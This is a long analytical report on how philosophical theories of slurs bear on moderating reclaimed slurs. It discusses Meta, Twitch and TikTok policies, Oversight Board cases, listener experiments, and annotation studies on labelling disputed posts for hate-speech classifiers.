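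A ban on the word would cover all three, because each contains it. People can ban a word because of its history, its associations or the person who introduced it. A word becomes a slur once the relevant people, usually members of the group it refers to, declare it one and enough others go along with them. "Colored", which Black Americans once used for themselves, became unacceptable in this way. But Jesse Jackson's 1988 call to stop using the word "black" failed because too many people had good associations with phrases like "Black Power".

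Most bans have exemptions. Sanctions against a country, for example, usually let medical supplies through. Similarly, members of a targeted group may use the slur with each other in some circumstances. Membership alone is not enough, and a gay man who uses the slur to sneer at a gay colleague can lose the exemption.

The exemption from the ban explains one case better than the theory that the slur has a second, friendly sense. A Black man who tells people "He said that I was a [slur]" must be using the word in its hostile sense, because he is reporting an insult. Yet his use need not offend anyone. People who describe abuse online often write sentences like this, and a classifier that has learned only "insult" and "greeting" may misclassify them.

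An obvious objection is that the ban itself needs explaining, since people presumably banned the f-word because it was already offensive. Anderson and Lepore reply that the word's history led to the ban, but the word offends because it is banned. Explaining the offence by the word's associations would be "to put the cart before the horse". They add that some slurs offend more than others because people with painful memories of a word have a stronger interest in getting rid of it. This is a large concession, since painful memories could explain much of the offence without any ban.

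Lepore has since changed his mind. In *Inflammatory Language* (2024), he writes that slurs are banned because they offend, which prohibitionism gets backwards, and that breaking other bans has quite different effects. Some religions forbid speaking the name of God, but that name is not a slur. The Russian Empire banned Ukrainian and Polish in the nineteenth century, and their words did not become slurs either.

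Jeshion raises a different problem with an example in which two homophobic friends are alone with a man who barely understands English. One of them calls him a homophobic slur that he has never heard, and he will never meet anyone who could explain it. Nobody takes offence, and nobody present cares about a ban, but the speaker has still derogated him. It therefore seems most sensible to treat the ban as one of the several sources of offence that Jeshion lists.

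### A word list without the exemption

A word list nearly implements prohibitionism, since it blocks a slur in a denial or a quotation as readily as in an insult. But it lacks prohibitionism's exemption for reclaimed uses.

Suppose 100 people post the coworker sentence: 30 straight men, 60 gay men who mean it warmly and 10 gay men who are sneering at a colleague. A ban that exempts friendly use within the group covers the 30 straight men and the 10 sneering gay men. The word list blocks all 100 posts, including the 60 that the ban permits. The list leaves out the exemption, though a platform that uses it may believe it is enforcing the community's own rule.

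Exempting every gay author would wrongly exempt the 10 who are sneering. To avoid this, a designer needs to know which circumstances cancel the exemption, but Anderson and Lepore leave open how groups create exemptions and what keeps them in force. They explain more about why outsiders should avoid a slur than about when group members may use it.

### Sounds and spellings

In their 2025 book, also called *Inflammatory Language*, Stojnić and Lepore attribute a slur's offensiveness to its articulations, the particular sounds and spellings in which people encounter it, rather than to an insulting meaning or a ban. They argue that these forms have acquired a shifting collection of bad associations through history and culture, and that hearing or seeing a form is enough to trigger them.

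The main evidence comes from cases where words caused offence because they accidentally resembled a slur, although nobody had used or even mentioned one. In 1999 a white official in Washington, DC described a budget with an old word for "stingy" that sounds like the n-word but is unrelated to it, and he resigned after the outcry. In Australia, Krispy Kreme apologised for an advertisement that replaced each "o" in "congratulations" with a doughnut, so that part of the word happened to match a racial slur.

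Changing how a word is written or pronounced can also make it less offensive, even though it remains the same word. The Mandarin name for the Yao people can be written in two ways that sound identical, but only the one containing the sign for "beast" is offensive. Writers in English use asterisks to make a word less offensive. Stojnić and Lepore think this can also explain the dispute over whether the n-word is less offensive without its final "r".

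Jeshion thinks the theory gives accidental resemblances too much weight. Outrage over them is very rare for slurs other than the n-word, and it is unsurprising that something resembling an offensive act sometimes offends people too. She would explain these cases with an additional mechanism instead of building a theory around them. Her example of the man who barely understands English also counts against this theory, because the word has no associations for him.

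Antony argues that a sound hurts people because they recognise it as a word with a particular history, typically a name that a group's oppressors gave it. Her example is a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who lit his pipe on the way out of a New York subway station. A police officer told him that if he let Morgenbesser get away with it, he would have to let everyone do it. Morgenbesser replied, "Who do you think you are, Kant?" The officer mistook "Kant" for the c-word and took him to the police station. Antony thinks the officer might have laughed if he had realised which word it was, although the sound would have been the same.

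Reclaimed slurs are an even clearer problem. A gay man and a straight man can pronounce the f-slur identically, and the straight man's use may still hurt a gay listener who enjoys hearing it from friends. Antony concludes that the difference lies in what the listener knows about the speaker. Stojnić and Lepore can say that members of the group use the bad associations for a friendly purpose, but they too need facts about who is speaking to explain why the same sound has different effects.

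This dispute matters in practice because word lists match spellings. A list that searches inside longer words can block an innocent one that happens to contain the letters of a slur, much as the doughnut advertisement caused offence by accident. Lists also miss disguised slurs, which matters if Antony is right that a target who works out which slur a speaker was attempting will take just as much offence despite the changed form. Hom gives the example of racists using "Monday" as a code for the n-word, which changes the form completely. A filter that looks for anything resembling the n-word will miss this insult, even though a reader who knows the code will recognise it.

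Hom also lists seven conditions that a full version of the theory would have to specify for the n-word: the speaker's group, the hearer's group, the speaker's attitude to the group, the relationship between the two people, the period, the country, and whether the exchange is fictional. Only three change between his racist example and his friendly one. The friendly speaker belongs to the group, has no bias against it, and is on friendly terms with the hearer.

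Hom means this as a criticism, because the list could also include tone of voice or whether the hearer is hungry, and a theory that allows any condition predicts very little. The three conditions that change are still a useful starting point for designing a classifier, and the coworker sentence contains none of them.

### What each theory requires of a classifier

In the table, "the text" means a single post without the author's profile, the thread or earlier messages. The first three rows cover theories about the word's meaning, the next three cover theories about the speaker's act, and the last two cover the ban and the articulation view.

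| Theory | What changes between derogatory and reclaimed use | What a classifier must see | Can the text alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sense | The sense the speaker intends | Topic, tone and relationship | Sometimes, if the post is long enough |
| Hidden "we" | Whether the speaker belongs to the group | The author's true membership | Only if the author states it honestly |
| Bigoted content used in protest | The speaker's purpose | The author's identity and views | Rarely in a short post |
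| Echo | The speaker's attitude to the insult | The target of the mockery and signs of irony | Sometimes, if the post quotes the insult |
| Role assignment | Who gains or loses power | The standing of author and target | Rarely, though a defiant reply may show it |
| Signal | What the choice of word suggests about the speaker | The author's group and how its members use the word | It shows the choice, but often not the group |
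| Ban with exemptions | Whether the speaker is exempt | Membership, permission and circumstances | Rarely; it shows only that the word occurs |
| Articulation | The use the speaker makes of the form's associations | The exact form, the author and the audience | It shows the spelling, but seldom the rest |

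## Writing a rule that allows reclaimed use

A platform has to choose a rule before theorists agree, and its moderators have to apply it to posts by people they know nothing about. The simplest rule bans the word. Three other rules allow some reclaimed use: a platform can permit a slur when speakers apply it to themselves, when the speaker belongs to the group it targets, or when the context shows no contempt.

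The first three posts in the table come from the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). The Board hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions. Meta deleted each of these three posts and later admitted its mistake. The last two posts are made-up examples of derogatory use.

| Post | Outright ban | Speakers may apply it to themselves | In-group speakers may use it | Allowed if context shows no contempt |
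|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drag queen uses the word for their own walk and clothes (Greece) | Removes | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| A music fan calls a friend "my [slur]" in a comment (Ecuador) | Removes | Removes | Depends on the fan's background | Allows |
| A video tells the story of a Dalit revolutionary whose name contains the word (India) | Removes | Removes | Depends on who made the video | Allows |
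| A gay man sneers at a gay colleague | Removes | Removes | Allows | Removes, if the sneer shows |
| A man writes "I was a disgusting [slur] until I found a wife" | Removes | Allows | Allows, if he still counts as a member | Removes |

An outright ban is the easiest rule to apply, because a moderator only has to recognise the word. It also stops bigots from passing off an insult as affection. But it wrongly blocks every reclaimed use and every mention, so nobody could write about the Indian revolutionary by name.

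If speakers may apply the word only to themselves, the moderator has to work out whom it refers to. The text often shows this, so the exception is fairly easy to apply, but it does not cover friends who use the word for each other. The fan in Ecuador, for example, described the comment as "a simple greeting of affection for a friend". The post about the bar is borderline because "The [slur]s are out tonight" does not show whether the author is one of them.

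A rule that allows only in-group speakers to use a slur depends on the speaker's group membership, which moderators can seldom check and which people may have good reason to hide where being gay is dangerous. It also excludes outsiders whose friends have given them permission. Another of the Board's cases was a rap battle in the United States, in which a Black rapper used the n-word and a white rapper answered by repeating the sequence with a slur for white people instead. Each used a slur for their own group, so the rule allows both. If the white rapper had quoted the original line to answer it, the rule would have forbidden the quote, even in a friendly contest.

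The context rule does best in the table but is the hardest to apply. A moderator may need the rest of the post, the thread, the language and some knowledge of local politics. When that context is missing, the moderator can't apply the rule, so the platform needs a default. The rule would also let a friendly straight man use a slur that gay men keep for themselves, unless the platform enforces that restriction separately.

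### How Meta, Twitch and TikTok word the exception

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". Meta allows slurs "used self-referentially or in an empowering way" if the speaker's intention is clear, but may remove the post if it is not. The exception does not mention whether the speaker must belong to the targeted group, so an outsider's empowering use could in principle qualify.

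Meta kept the exception when it rewrote the policy in January 2025. It had previously required people to "clearly indicate their intent", but now requires only that the intention be clear. As written, the new rule is slightly more generous, since an intention can be clear even if the writer doesn't state it.

Other parts of the rewrite loosened the policy much more. For example, Meta now allows users to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation, yet it may remove a gay man's post containing a reclaimed slur because a moderator could not tell what he meant.

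Twitch's *Slurs Education Resource* has a broader exception, allowing certain words "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" when that intent is clear. This fits the Ecuadorian greeting better than Meta's wording. Twitch also allows slurs in music, and lets people sing along, as long as the song is not hateful. But it tells users to put the impact of their words before their intent, and warns that members of their own group may take a word as a slur even when they didn't mean it as one. It also prohibits slurs in profiles, although a profile is an obvious place for people to describe themselves with a reclaimed word.

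TikTok's 2020 *Community Guidelines* banned all slurs unless people had reappropriated them or used them self-referentially. TikTok has since rewritten the guidelines, but its software still starts by looking for particular words. According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), the software uses keyword lists to find variants of forbidden terms, and language-processing models for words that are hateful only in some contexts. Human moderators then review posts that the software flags as suspicious but cannot classify.

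### Five reviews of one post

In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arabic culture posted a carousel, a single post made up of several pictures. Each picture showed a different Arabic word that people use against men they consider effeminate. The caption, in Arabic and English, explained that the author had suffered abuse with one of the words, did not condone their use and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) gives the sequence of reviews that followed:

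1. A user reported the post for nudity or sexual activity, and a moderator left it up.
2. Another user reported it as sexual solicitation, and a different moderator removed it as hate speech.
3. The author appealed, and a third moderator restored it.
4. Someone reported it as hate speech, and a fourth moderator removed it.
5. The author appealed again, and a fifth moderator upheld the removal.

All five moderators spoke fluent Arabic. Meta could not explain why three of them made the wrong decision, because it does not require moderators to record their reasons. Meta restored the post after an employee happened to flag it for internal review. The Board pointed out that posts in English and posts from accounts with many American followers are more likely to be flagged this way.

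The author told the Board that homophobic trolls mass-report the account's posts. Repeated reports can lead to a wrongful removal even when moderators are fairly accurate. If each moderator has a one in ten chance of wrongly removing a reclaimed post, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five moderators reviewing it independently will remove it.

The Board found that two exceptions covered the post, one for empowering use and one for quoting hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness. It held that authors do not always have to state their intention, and that stating it does not always excuse them, but that a statement like this one should have alerted the moderators. Meta had justified restoring the post more narrowly, saying that it discussed slurs and drew attention to the hurt they cause.

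The post is an example of a problem that Zeman (2025), in *The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument*, considers unsolved. Some philosophers are stricter about quoting slurs than about reclaiming them, and it is unclear which attitude should apply when people quote a slur to reclaim it. For a platform that permits both, the post was an easy case because it included an explanation in two languages, which an ordinary greeting between friends would not.

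The Board also criticised Meta's slur lists. Meta keeps a separate list for each "market", a combination of countries and languages, and this post fell under both the Arabic list and the one for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. After the Board took the case, Meta reviewed one of the words, deleted it from the Arabic list and kept it on the Maghreb one. That makes sense for a word whose offensiveness varies by region, but the Board could not tell whether Meta applies one market's list to posts everywhere.

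It recommended that Meta publish how it creates, enforces and audits the lists, including whether enforcement depends on where a post comes from or which region it is about. It also thought Meta needed regular advice in each country from the minorities the slurs target. It asked Meta to translate its internal guidance for moderators, then available only in English, into Modern Standard Arabic.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, Meta declined to translate the guidance because all its reviewers read English and translations would lag behind frequent changes, but it published an overview of the lists. Regional teams study how people use a word locally and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing it, then policy teams review the proposal. Meta checks every year whether each word is still offensive, so it can remove a word that a community has reclaimed.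 But the overview sets no minimum share of derogatory uses among those examples, which would matter a great deal for a word that is halfway through reclamation.

According to the overview, Meta leans by default towards treating a post as a violation if context is lacking and no other permitted use applies. It would probably remove the friend's post about the bar.

### When is an intention clear?

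In January 2025, shortly before protests against Argentina's government, an Instagram user in the country posted a poem across eight images. It attacked the government's policies and the indifference of people who thought the policies did not affect them. The second image contained slurs for gay men and trans women. Meta's software flagged that image but missed another slur in the fourth. It sent only the second image to a moderator, who removed it, and another reviewer agreed with the removal.

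According to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, the slurs were virtually impossible to judge without the rest of the poem. The Board recommended that moderators see every image in a post before deciding. Software that examines each image separately also lacks that context, even if it follows the written rule perfectly.

Even seeing the whole poem might not have been enough. Meta told the Board that it does not ask reviewers to infer what a speaker intends, but lets them consider intent that is clear from the content itself, as in a post that states "I denounce the use of [slur]". Meta worries that guessing at intentions invites bias, a reasonable concern when moderators know nothing about the author. But if "clear" means "stated", the more generous wording of January 2025 changes little in practice, because the exception protects people who explain that they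 are reclaiming a word but not most of those who simply use it with friends. The Board doubted that reviewers had enough freedom to judge intent.

Meta has made similar mistakes elsewhere. In the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, Meta deleted an image from a Brazilian carousel about older lesbian couples. That image contained no slur, but two of the others did. In the Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, Meta removed a performer's video because they called themselves a "[slur] martyr" in the caption. The performer told the Board that the post helped them get bookings.

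Cases like these cannot show how often Meta errs, because the Oversight Board chooses them from appeals by people whose posts Meta removed. In 2022 the Board noted that Meta's accuracy checks did not separately measure how well moderators distinguish reclaimed slurs from hate speech. By June 2026 Meta had launched a first version of a new accuracy measure but, according to the Board, had not yet shared the data from it.

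### How listeners react to a reclaimed slur

Experiments on listeners cast doubt on an assumption made so far in this report, that reclaimed uses are harmless and deleting one is therefore always a false positive.

The evidence that reclamation helps comes mainly from the people who do it, such as the self-labellers who felt more powerful in the study by Galinsky and colleagues. Zeman also cites a 2015 experiment by Gaucher and colleagues in which reclaiming a sexual slur for women made women less likely to endorse myths about rape.

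Dominik Puchała, Michał Bilewicz and Aleksandra Świderska at the University of Warsaw ran three experiments on how overhearing a reclaimed slur affects people (Petrova, 2026, *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*). In the first, 489 heterosexual Polish adults believed they were evaluating software that clarifies conversations in crowded places. Some heard neutral remarks about gay people and others heard an anti-gay slur. The researchers told half of those who heard the slur that the recording came from a pride parade, and the rest that it came from an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then rated the offensiveness of new recordings of ordinary anti-gay hate speech.

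Conservative and moderate participants who had heard the slur in the pride setting rated the later hate speech as less offensive than those who had heard neutral remarks. They also became less accepting of gay people, for example as neighbours or relatives. Liberals showed no significant desensitisation. In a second experiment, with 242 conservative heterosexual adults, the reclaimed slur again desensitised listeners.

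The third experiment involved 181 gay people in Poland. Hearing the slur in the pride setting lowered their mood about as much as hearing traditional hate speech did. Software that analysed their facial expressions also measured similar levels of negative emotion. Hearing the reclaimed slur did not protect them from the hate speech that followed. But neither kind of recording reduced their sense of personal power or increased their internalised homophobia.

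These results are compatible with Galinsky's, because a word can strengthen the person who chooses it and still upset someone who overhears it. The participants heard strangers and had little besides the supposed location to suggest that the use was friendly, so their experience was much closer to seeing a stranger's public post than to getting a message from a friend. Anti-gay rhetoric is also common in Polish public life, which may make the word harder to hear as friendly than it would be elsewhere. Petrova gives the direction of the effects but not their size, which matters because a slight drop in a listener's mood would be a much weaker reason to delete a post than a large drop.

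The linguistics talk *Don't you know that you're toxic?* presented evidence that reclamation makes slurs much less derogatory but does not remove the derogation completely. The reduction appeared while people were still taking in the sentence, before they could have consciously reasoned that speakers do not insult their own group. Jeshion's view that the friendly use becomes a convention fits this result better than theories on which hearers must work out that the speaker is protesting or joking. The abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so the finding is preliminary.

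Quotation does not make a slur harmless either. Zeman cites experiments by Cepollaro and colleagues in which people found slurs in reported speech less derogatory than slurs used directly, but still offensive. In other experiments he discusses, even a single printed slur triggered negative associations. Those participants did not belong to the targeted group, so the results are better evidence of how slurs spread prejudice than of how they hurt their targets.

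### Should a platform ban the word after all?

The philosophers Alba Moreno Zurita and Eduardo Pérez-Navarro, whose work Zeman examines, make the most general argument for caution. They call a context controlled when speakers know their audience well enough to predict how it will take a slur. They argue that a slur always derogates in an uncontrolled context, and that even in a controlled one, each use makes the word feel less forbidden and so more likely to be used where it does harm. Their example is a group of progressive friends who use a slur to mock bigots. Nobody in the group feels insulted, but with repetition the friends may grow less sensitive to the word and let it slip elsewhere.

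The first two Warsaw experiments suggest that something like this happens to conservative listeners. A public post is also nearly a textbook case of an uncontrolled context, since the author cannot know who will read it. Taken strictly, the argument would support banning slurs in public posts but not in private groups.

Moreno Zurita and Pérez-Navarro think every use of a slur has a moral downside that speakers have to weigh against its benefits, and that reclaiming a word can be worth it. Zeman replies that this reasoning fits some speakers badly. Some Roma in Romania do not speak Romani and have had little choice but to use the slur as the name of their own group. He finds it paternalistic for outsiders to insist that they weigh the benefits and downsides each time they name their group. Other members of the group have a better claim to ask for restraint. A platform's total ban would go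 further than either demand, because it would stop these speakers from using the word there at all.

Zeman also notes that reclamation works by making a use of the slur normal, so a platform that deletes every repetition would obstruct the change that might eventually make the slur less harmful. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban, though it assumes that reclamation will succeed. Zeman cites the philosopher Cassie Herbert, who warns that failed attempts can reinforce the oppression they were meant to fight, but who still does not want to ban them.

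The harm to listeners matters, but a ban is a crude way to prevent it. The Warsaw participants overheard strangers, and a platform can reduce such encounters without deleting anything. TikTok, for example, can leave a video up but keep it out of the For You feed, which recommends videos to a broad audience, and it lets viewers filter what they see. A post with a reclaimed slur could then stay visible to followers who know the author, while fewer strangers would come across it.

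This would suit insular reclamation, but it would suit pride reclamation much less, because that depends on the public hearing the word. The drag performer who relied on posts for bookings also needed strangers to see them.

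## Labelling examples when members of the group disagree

A trained classifier cannot learn a rule like Meta's until people have used the rule to label thousands of posts, and researchers usually test the classifier against labels made the same way. Suppose the labellers marked 20 friendly posts as derogatory in a test set of 100 posts. A classifier that judged every post correctly would score 80%, while one that repeated all the labellers' mistakes would score 100%.

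This example assumes that each post has a correct label. If gay men disagree about whether the f-word in a post is derogatory, the post may not have one. Giving it a single label hides that disagreement from anyone who uses the post to train or test a classifier.

### Four categories for 40,000 comments

Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, assembled 39,811 Reddit comments containing the f-slur, the n-word or a slur for transgender people. They included forums that support the targeted groups as well as hostile and general ones, because a random sample would have contained few reclaimed uses. Three of their four categories come from Hom's 2008 paper, and they added a fourth for homonyms, which are unrelated words spelled like a slur.

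| Category | Example | Comments | Share the two annotators had disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | "lol don't be a [slur]" | 20,531 | 9% |
| Appropriative (reclaimed) | "get in [slur] Formation everyone" | 553 | 68% |
| Other non-derogatory, such as quotation, discussion or objecting to a slur | "[slur] is a slur please don't use it" | 16,729 | 35% |
| Homonym | Short for a car's transmission | 1,998 | 32% |

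The researchers chose 20 annotators of different sexualities, ethnicities and genders from 412 applicants. After two days of training, the annotators worked in pairs, matched to be as unlike each other as possible. The pairs agreed on 78.6% of the comments (kappa 0.60), and the researchers resolved the disagreements themselves.

That average is a poor guide to reclaimed uses, which make up only 1.4% of the comments. Both annotators recognised about 177 of the 553 reclaimed uses, and the researchers decided the labels for the other 376 or so. A classifier trained on this corpus to find reclaimed slurs would therefore learn mostly from the researchers' judgement. Its training data would also include only about 20 reclaimed uses of the n-word, or 0.16% of the comments containing it. One likely reason is that the researchers searched for the spelling with a final "r", which the friendly form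 in AAE doesn't have.

Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. Kurrek and colleagues took 100 comments labelled derogatory from a forum where trans people parody discussions of trans issues, and labelled them again after reading each commenter's history and the whole thread. They changed 44 of the labels. Annotators had disputed only 9% of derogatory labels overall, so in many of these 44 cases both annotators had probably made the same mistake. Parody is unusually hard to judge, so the error rate in the rest of the corpus may be much lower.

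### One post, two supposed authors

Kurrek's annotators came from many groups, so some of their disputes may have been between members of a targeted group and outsiders. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited only Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women, and let each of them choose a slur that their community had reclaimed. ("IYKYK" stands for "if you know, you know".) They used 300 posts, on which Chance and Chang later tested language models: 100 with the f-word, 100 with the n-word and 100 with the b-word. Each of the 21 annotators labelled the 100 posts for one slur. They saw only the text, and answered these questions:

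- If the author belongs to the group, is this pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither?
- Without assuming anything about the author, is the use derogatory?
- Whom is the slur aimed at?
- What is the main context, for example a quotation, sarcasm or a discussion of identity? Annotators could add a second context.
- Should a moderation model report the post as hate speech if the author belongs to the group?
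- Should it report the post if the author does not?

The last two questions differ only in the supposed author, so they work like a small experiment. The table shows the annotators' answers, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), and the gap between their answers and Perspective's scores.

| | f-word | n-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would report, in-group author | 29% | 24% | 41% |
| Would report, out-group author | 56% | 54% | 56% |
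| Agreement on type of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Agreement on derogatory use | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on reporting, in-group author | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Agreement on reporting, out-group author | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gap from Perspective, in-group author | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Gap from Perspective, out-group author | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Across all three slurs, annotators would report 32% of posts if the author belonged to the group and 56% if not. The author's identity therefore matters to them, as most of the philosophical theories predict. But identity alone does not determine their decision, since they would still report many in-group posts and leave many out-group posts unreported.

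They also disagreed about which posts to report. Agreement was lowest on the type of reclamation, and the annotators did not unanimously label any post as pride reclamation or any post as insular. Merging the two types into a single "reclaimed" label hardly raised agreement, which was then 0.10 for the f-word, −0.03 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. These annotators could not apply Jeshion's distinction consistently to single posts, though it may be useful for describing a word's history.

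The score of −0.06 for the n-word is surprising because, if the community simply banned outsiders from using the word, Black annotators should have agreed to report nearly every post by an outsider. Instead, they would have left up almost half. This does not refute Anderson and Lepore, because people can find a post offensive without wanting software to report it as hate speech. The score could also mean that some annotators wanted nearly all such posts reported and others wanted very few reported.

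### Why did they disagree?

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One annotator took the post "[slur]s want a lemonade moment so bad" to be about Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Other posts used the b-word for a dog or the f-word for cigarettes, and the questions had no option for homonyms.

The instructions may have added to the confusion by telling annotators that a derogatory use can include mock impoliteness. A friendly insult between two gay men could then count as both derogatory and reclaimed. Chance and colleagues also gave the annotators no training, because they wanted to avoid biasing them and believed that these recruits already understood why careful labelling matters.

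Training and discussion can raise agreement. In *SLAyiNG*, a paper on a dataset of queer slang (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), four co-authors labelled the same 25 sentences. Their agreement on whether a sentence was harmful rose from 78% to 88% after they discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. It is hard to know whether people in such discussions discover a judgement they already share or adopt the view of whoever wrote the guidelines.

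Guidelines also can't supply facts that are missing from the text. When 33 volunteers labelled samples of the slang dataset, their agreement with the main annotator was 0.66 on harm but only 0.22 on whether the author belonged to the group, measured by Gwet's AC1, another score that corrects for chance. The samples deliberately included many uncertain cases, but the gap between the scores suggests that readers often can't tell from a sentence whether its author belongs to the group.

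More context would probably not remove every disagreement. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators. One, a trans person, did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged more to cisgender gay men. The study counted this annotator as in-group, but they regarded the word as out-group language. Interviewees who had labelled the b-word described differences between countries and generations. Both interviewees who had labelled the n-word thought that only Black people should use it, and one considered the form with a final "r" more malicious.

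The sample was small and self-selected. Of the 54 people who filled in the screening survey, 21 finished the task. The researchers recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, so the annotators knew far more than most people about how moderation software works. The paper is also inconsistent about how many people labelled each slur. Most of it, including its counts of labels, gives six annotators for the f-word, six for the n-word and nine for the b-word, but the account of recruitment gives nine for the f-word and six for the b-word. We therefore can't use these agreement scores to estimate how much Black people or gay people disagree in general, but they do show that recruiting members of the group is not enough to produce a consensus.

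### Which author does Perspective assume?

To compare Perspective with the annotators, Chance and colleagues subtracted its score for attacks on identity from the share of annotators who would report the post. The gap in the table is the average size of that difference. For the n-word, the gap was 0.42 when the author was assumed to be in the group and 0.14 when the author was assumed to be outside it. Perspective never scored a post containing the n-word below 0.40. In effect, it scored Black authors' posts containing the word much as the annotators would have judged posts by outsiders.

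The small out-group gap does not show that Perspective can pick out the harmful posts. Annotators would report 54% of n-word posts by outsiders, but they agreed on which ones no more often than chance would predict. With six annotators and only chance agreement, the share who would report a given post will typically differ from 54% by about 15 percentage points. A program that scored every one of these posts 0.54 would therefore come about as close to the annotators as Perspective did.

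Perspective scored some posts containing the f-slur too high and others too low. Its score for "Smoking 20 [slur]s at once is insanity" was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report the post if the author were in the group. Its score for "Shut up [slur] bag" was 0.90 lower than the share who would report it from an outsider. Perspective therefore gave that insult at most 0.10, although almost any word list would have flagged it.

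The gaps depend on treating Perspective's score as a prediction of how many annotators will object, but the score was not designed for that. The direction of the errors is still consistent with an earlier check by Kurrek and colleagues. They ran 100 random comments from each of their categories through Perspective and found that reclaimed and other non-derogatory uses scored as high as derogatory ones. A comment in which someone recalled a stranger calling them a slur scored 0.889.

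### Annotators' beliefs and identities

Annotators' labels vary with their political attitudes as well as their group membership. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57) and posts in African American English as slightly more racist (correlation 0.09).

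In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. More conservative annotators gave significantly higher racism ratings to posts in African American English that contained the n-word without its final "r". A team that recruits annotators without asking about their beliefs could therefore end up with a classifier that penalises reclaimed uses. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts also correlated somewhat more strongly with the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other people (0.17), but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

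Black and white annotators did not differ in how they rated AAE posts, though the researchers had expected them to. Later work has more often found differences between groups. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested whether annotators' backgrounds help explain polarised labels and found a link with ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examined.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) measured such differences for eight groups. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic each of 6,822 posts would be to the group it was about. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm that members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, but in posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw. Because the direction of disagreement varied by group, a designer could not correct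 outsiders' labels just by raising the threshold. The posts came from a collection of machine-written text about minorities, so the results are better evidence of how people judge statements about a group than of how they judge slurs.

### Three ways to use a disputed label

Suppose that three gay and three straight annotators read "The [slur]s are out tonight" and decide whether a classifier should flag it. If the author is gay, one of the gay annotators and all three straight ones would flag it. If the author is straight, all six would. The people building the classifier could turn these answers into labels in three ways:

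| Method | Label if the author is gay | Label if the author is straight |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all six | Harmful (4 of 6) | Harmful (6 of 6) |
| In-group annotators only, by majority | Harmless (1 of 3) | Harmful (3 of 3) |
| Whole distribution | 0.67 harmful | 1.00 harmful |

**Majority vote** is simple and gives a platform the yes-or-no answer it eventually needs. Here it hides that two of the three gay annotators accepted the post from a gay author, and the classifier learns from the resulting labels that the author makes no difference. The voting rule also affects how inaccurate an existing classifier appears. Chance and colleagues measured the distance between Perspective's output and their annotators' judgements of n-word posts by supposed in-group authors. The distance was 0.74 when a post counted as reportable only if a majority wanted it reported, but 0.27 when one annotator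 was enough.

**Using only in-group annotators** stops outsiders from outvoting the people the slur targets. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) labels emotions in AAE posts this way. But it may make little difference in training. Suvarna and colleagues trained the same model on three sets of labels and tested it on 669 posts. The model matched in-group judgements 75.2% of the time when trained on in-group labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of both groups, and 72.3% with out-group labels. In-group labels therefore beat the majority vote by about two posts.

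A small in-group panel can also misrepresent its own group. Suppose 60% of gay men would accept a post and 40% would reject it. Most members of a randomly chosen panel of three would reject it about 35% of the time. Larger panels would reduce that risk but expose more people to abuse directed at them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) recommends at least fair pay, clear warnings and mental-health support for this work.

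**Keeping the whole distribution** means using the share of annotators who chose each label, known as a soft label, as the target in training. Training usually minimises a penalty called cross-entropy. If y is the share of annotators who would flag a post and p is the classifier's output, then

penalty = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

With a majority label, y is 1 and the penalty keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty. With the soft label for the gay author's post, y is 0.67 and the penalty is lowest when p is also 0.67. Raising p to 0.99 would more than double the penalty, from 0.64 to 1.54. The platform still has to choose a threshold for removing posts. If the classifier outputs 0.67, the post would be removed at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

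The evidence for soft labels is mixed. Muhumuza and colleagues trained classifiers on a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on the majority labels was right on about 80% of the posts where the annotators agreed and 58% of those where they disagreed. Soft labels left both figures almost unchanged. Predicting each annotator's answer separately and averaging the results lowered accuracy on the posts where they disagreed to 55%.

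But that test counts a prediction as right when it matches the majority label, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier predicts the split among annotators. The alternatives did make the classifier less confident in its mistakes on posts where annotators were divided between hateful and offensive. Its average confidence in those mistakes fell from 0.71 with majority labels to 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with separate predictions. Lower confidence could be useful to a platform that sends uncertain posts to a human moderator.

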